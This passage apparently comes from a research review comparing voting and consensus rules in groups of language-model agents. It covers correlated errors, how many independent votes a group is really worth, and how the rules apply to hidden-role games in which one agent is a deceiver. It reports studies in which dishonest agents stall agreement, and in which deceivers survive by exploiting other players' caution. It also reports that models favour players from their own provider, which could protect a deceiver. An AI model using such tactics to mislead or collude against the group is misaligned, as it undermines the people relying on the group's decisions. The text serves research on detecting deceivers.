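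| Test | Average under voting | Average under consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The murder mysteries are the task closest to finding a deceiver. Voting seemed to have a large advantage on them with the smaller model, but this largely disappeared with Llama 3 70B. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the smaller model, unlike the larger one, failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or under a consensus rule. The result is therefore weak evidence about which rule is better for solving murders.

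SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and requiring everyone to agree did best. Voting did better when the text contained an answer. In a hidden-role game, strict agreement rules would likewise prevent wrong ejections, but they would also let more deceivers stay.

Approval voting, which lets each agent support as many answers as it likes, failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases. The agents often approved every answer, causing a tie. If players in a meeting could name several suspects, an agreeable model might also endorse every accusation.

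Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average. Voting took 3.38, partly because nobody could vote before the third round. Longer discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy on StrategyQA. Having each agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy there by 3.3 points on average, and letting agents see one another's answers without discussion raised it by 7.4. Players in a hidden-role game need discussion to share what they saw, but they could still write down their suspicions before anyone else speaks.

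In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, which rule worked better also depended on model size. Consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters, and voting worked better for models with about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to accept the first or most common line of reasoning even when it was wrong. But consensus helped an 8-billion-parameter model in Kaesberg's knowledge tests, so model size alone isn't enough to choose a rule.

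### A dishonest member

In those experiments, every agent was trying to find the right answer. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, studied groups with members who secretly tried to prevent agreement. Each honest agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. The game stopped when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. No number was better than any other, so the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy.

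Groups often failed to agree even when no members were dishonest. Groups run by Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and those run by Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning agents that some might be dishonest, when none were, reduced Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Players in hidden-role games always have this warning, but those games do include dishonest players.

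Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones. The dishonest agents mostly caused the group to run out of time, and it rarely settled on an invalid result. This was partly because stopping required votes from two-thirds of all agents, so abstaining had the same effect as voting to continue. With four dishonest agents, stopping took eight votes out of twelve, so if none of the four voted to stop, one hesitant honest agent could keep the group going. In a hidden-role game where skips count, deceivers can similarly use the crewmates' caution to survive without framing anyone.

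A lower threshold makes it harder to block a decision, but it doesn't ensure a good one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) compares two approaches. One scores all the answers, and the other accepts a leader's proposal once it has majority or two-thirds support. The scoring system was more accurate. But the researchers assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about halfway down the list under the majority rule and a third of the way down under the two-thirds rule, which put the voting methods at a disadvantage.

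### Why more voters may add little

The classical argument for majority voting assumes that voters make independent errors. If five voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same errors.

A common way to measure this loss is to estimate how many independent votes a group is worth. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is

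*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous vote by models is weaker evidence than it appears. Weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve.

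Groups of voters do especially badly when their errors favour the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that adding samples from the same model moves the group towards that model's most common answer. If the model names Blue 60% of the time and Black 40%, a large enough group of copies will almost always choose Blue. This helps if Blue is the deceiver, but makes the error almost certain if Blue is innocent. A plurality vote can still succeed when most votes are wrong, if the wrong votes are split among several players. For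 example, if 40% of votes name the deceiver and 20% name each of three innocent players, a large group will usually eject the deceiver.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the effect with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. When the same model was sampled repeatedly, the median correlation between the scores underlying its votes was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. The correlation was about 0.6 between open models from different families.

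Their formula shows what this means for a very large group. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the underlying scores have a correlation of ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% for one voter to about 14% for an unlimited number, and no further.

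Copies in a hidden-role game may be less alike than these figures suggest, because each player sees different events. But they share habits of interpretation, such as distrusting anyone who stands still, and they may imitate one another during discussion. To estimate the number of effective votes in such a group, researchers would have to measure how often players with different observations make the same mistake.

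Using different models should help, though it is unclear how best to choose them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Choosing the strongest model from each company may therefore provide less variety than expected. After accounting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on shared errors in bad cases, such as faulty programs. Measuring which models fail together is safer than choosing them by developer.

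### Favouring players from the same provider

Models from the same provider may also favour one another. In Agent Island, a game based on the television show *Survivor*, seven models with anonymous names talk privately, make speeches and vote secretly to remove one player at a time. When two are left, the five eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy's *Agent Island* (2026) analysed 999 games involving 49 models and looked at final votes between finalists from different providers.

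Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after Murphy adjusted for some providers' finalists being more popular in general. The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

A preference of this size can decide a close vote. If each of five voters was equally likely to support either finalist, shifting all five by 8.3 percentage points toward one finalist would raise that finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 65%.

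The models weren't told one another's identities, so this doesn't prove that they recognised models from their own provider. They may have preferred arguments and strategies similar to their own. Agent Island also has no hidden deceiver, and its final vote rewards a player instead of accusing one. But a similar preference in a hidden-role game could protect a deceiver that comes from the same provider as most of the voters. Researchers can test for this by replaying the same meeting with the deceiver's statements written by models from different providers.

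### Choosing a threshold from recorded votes

Li and Hai also tested a way to choose how many approvals a group should require. They used half of their questions to estimate how often each model approved good and bad cases and how often the models' errors coincided. They then picked the number of approvals with the lowest expected loss and tested it on the other half. They varied the group size from three to nine members and the weight given to approving a bad case relative to rejecting a good one.

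A simple majority vote had an average loss of 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold based on the members' error rates and the losses assigned to wrong decisions, while treating the members' errors as independent, reduced the average loss to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the threshold to the voters and the assigned losses, which is much easier than estimating every correlation between voters' errors.

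Researchers could do the same with saved meetings from a hidden-role game, counting accusations instead of approvals and including the deceivers' ballots. They would still need to test the new rule in live games, because it could change how players vote. For example, if an ejection requires four accusations, a cautious player may accuse more freely, since its vote is less likely to remove someone by itself.
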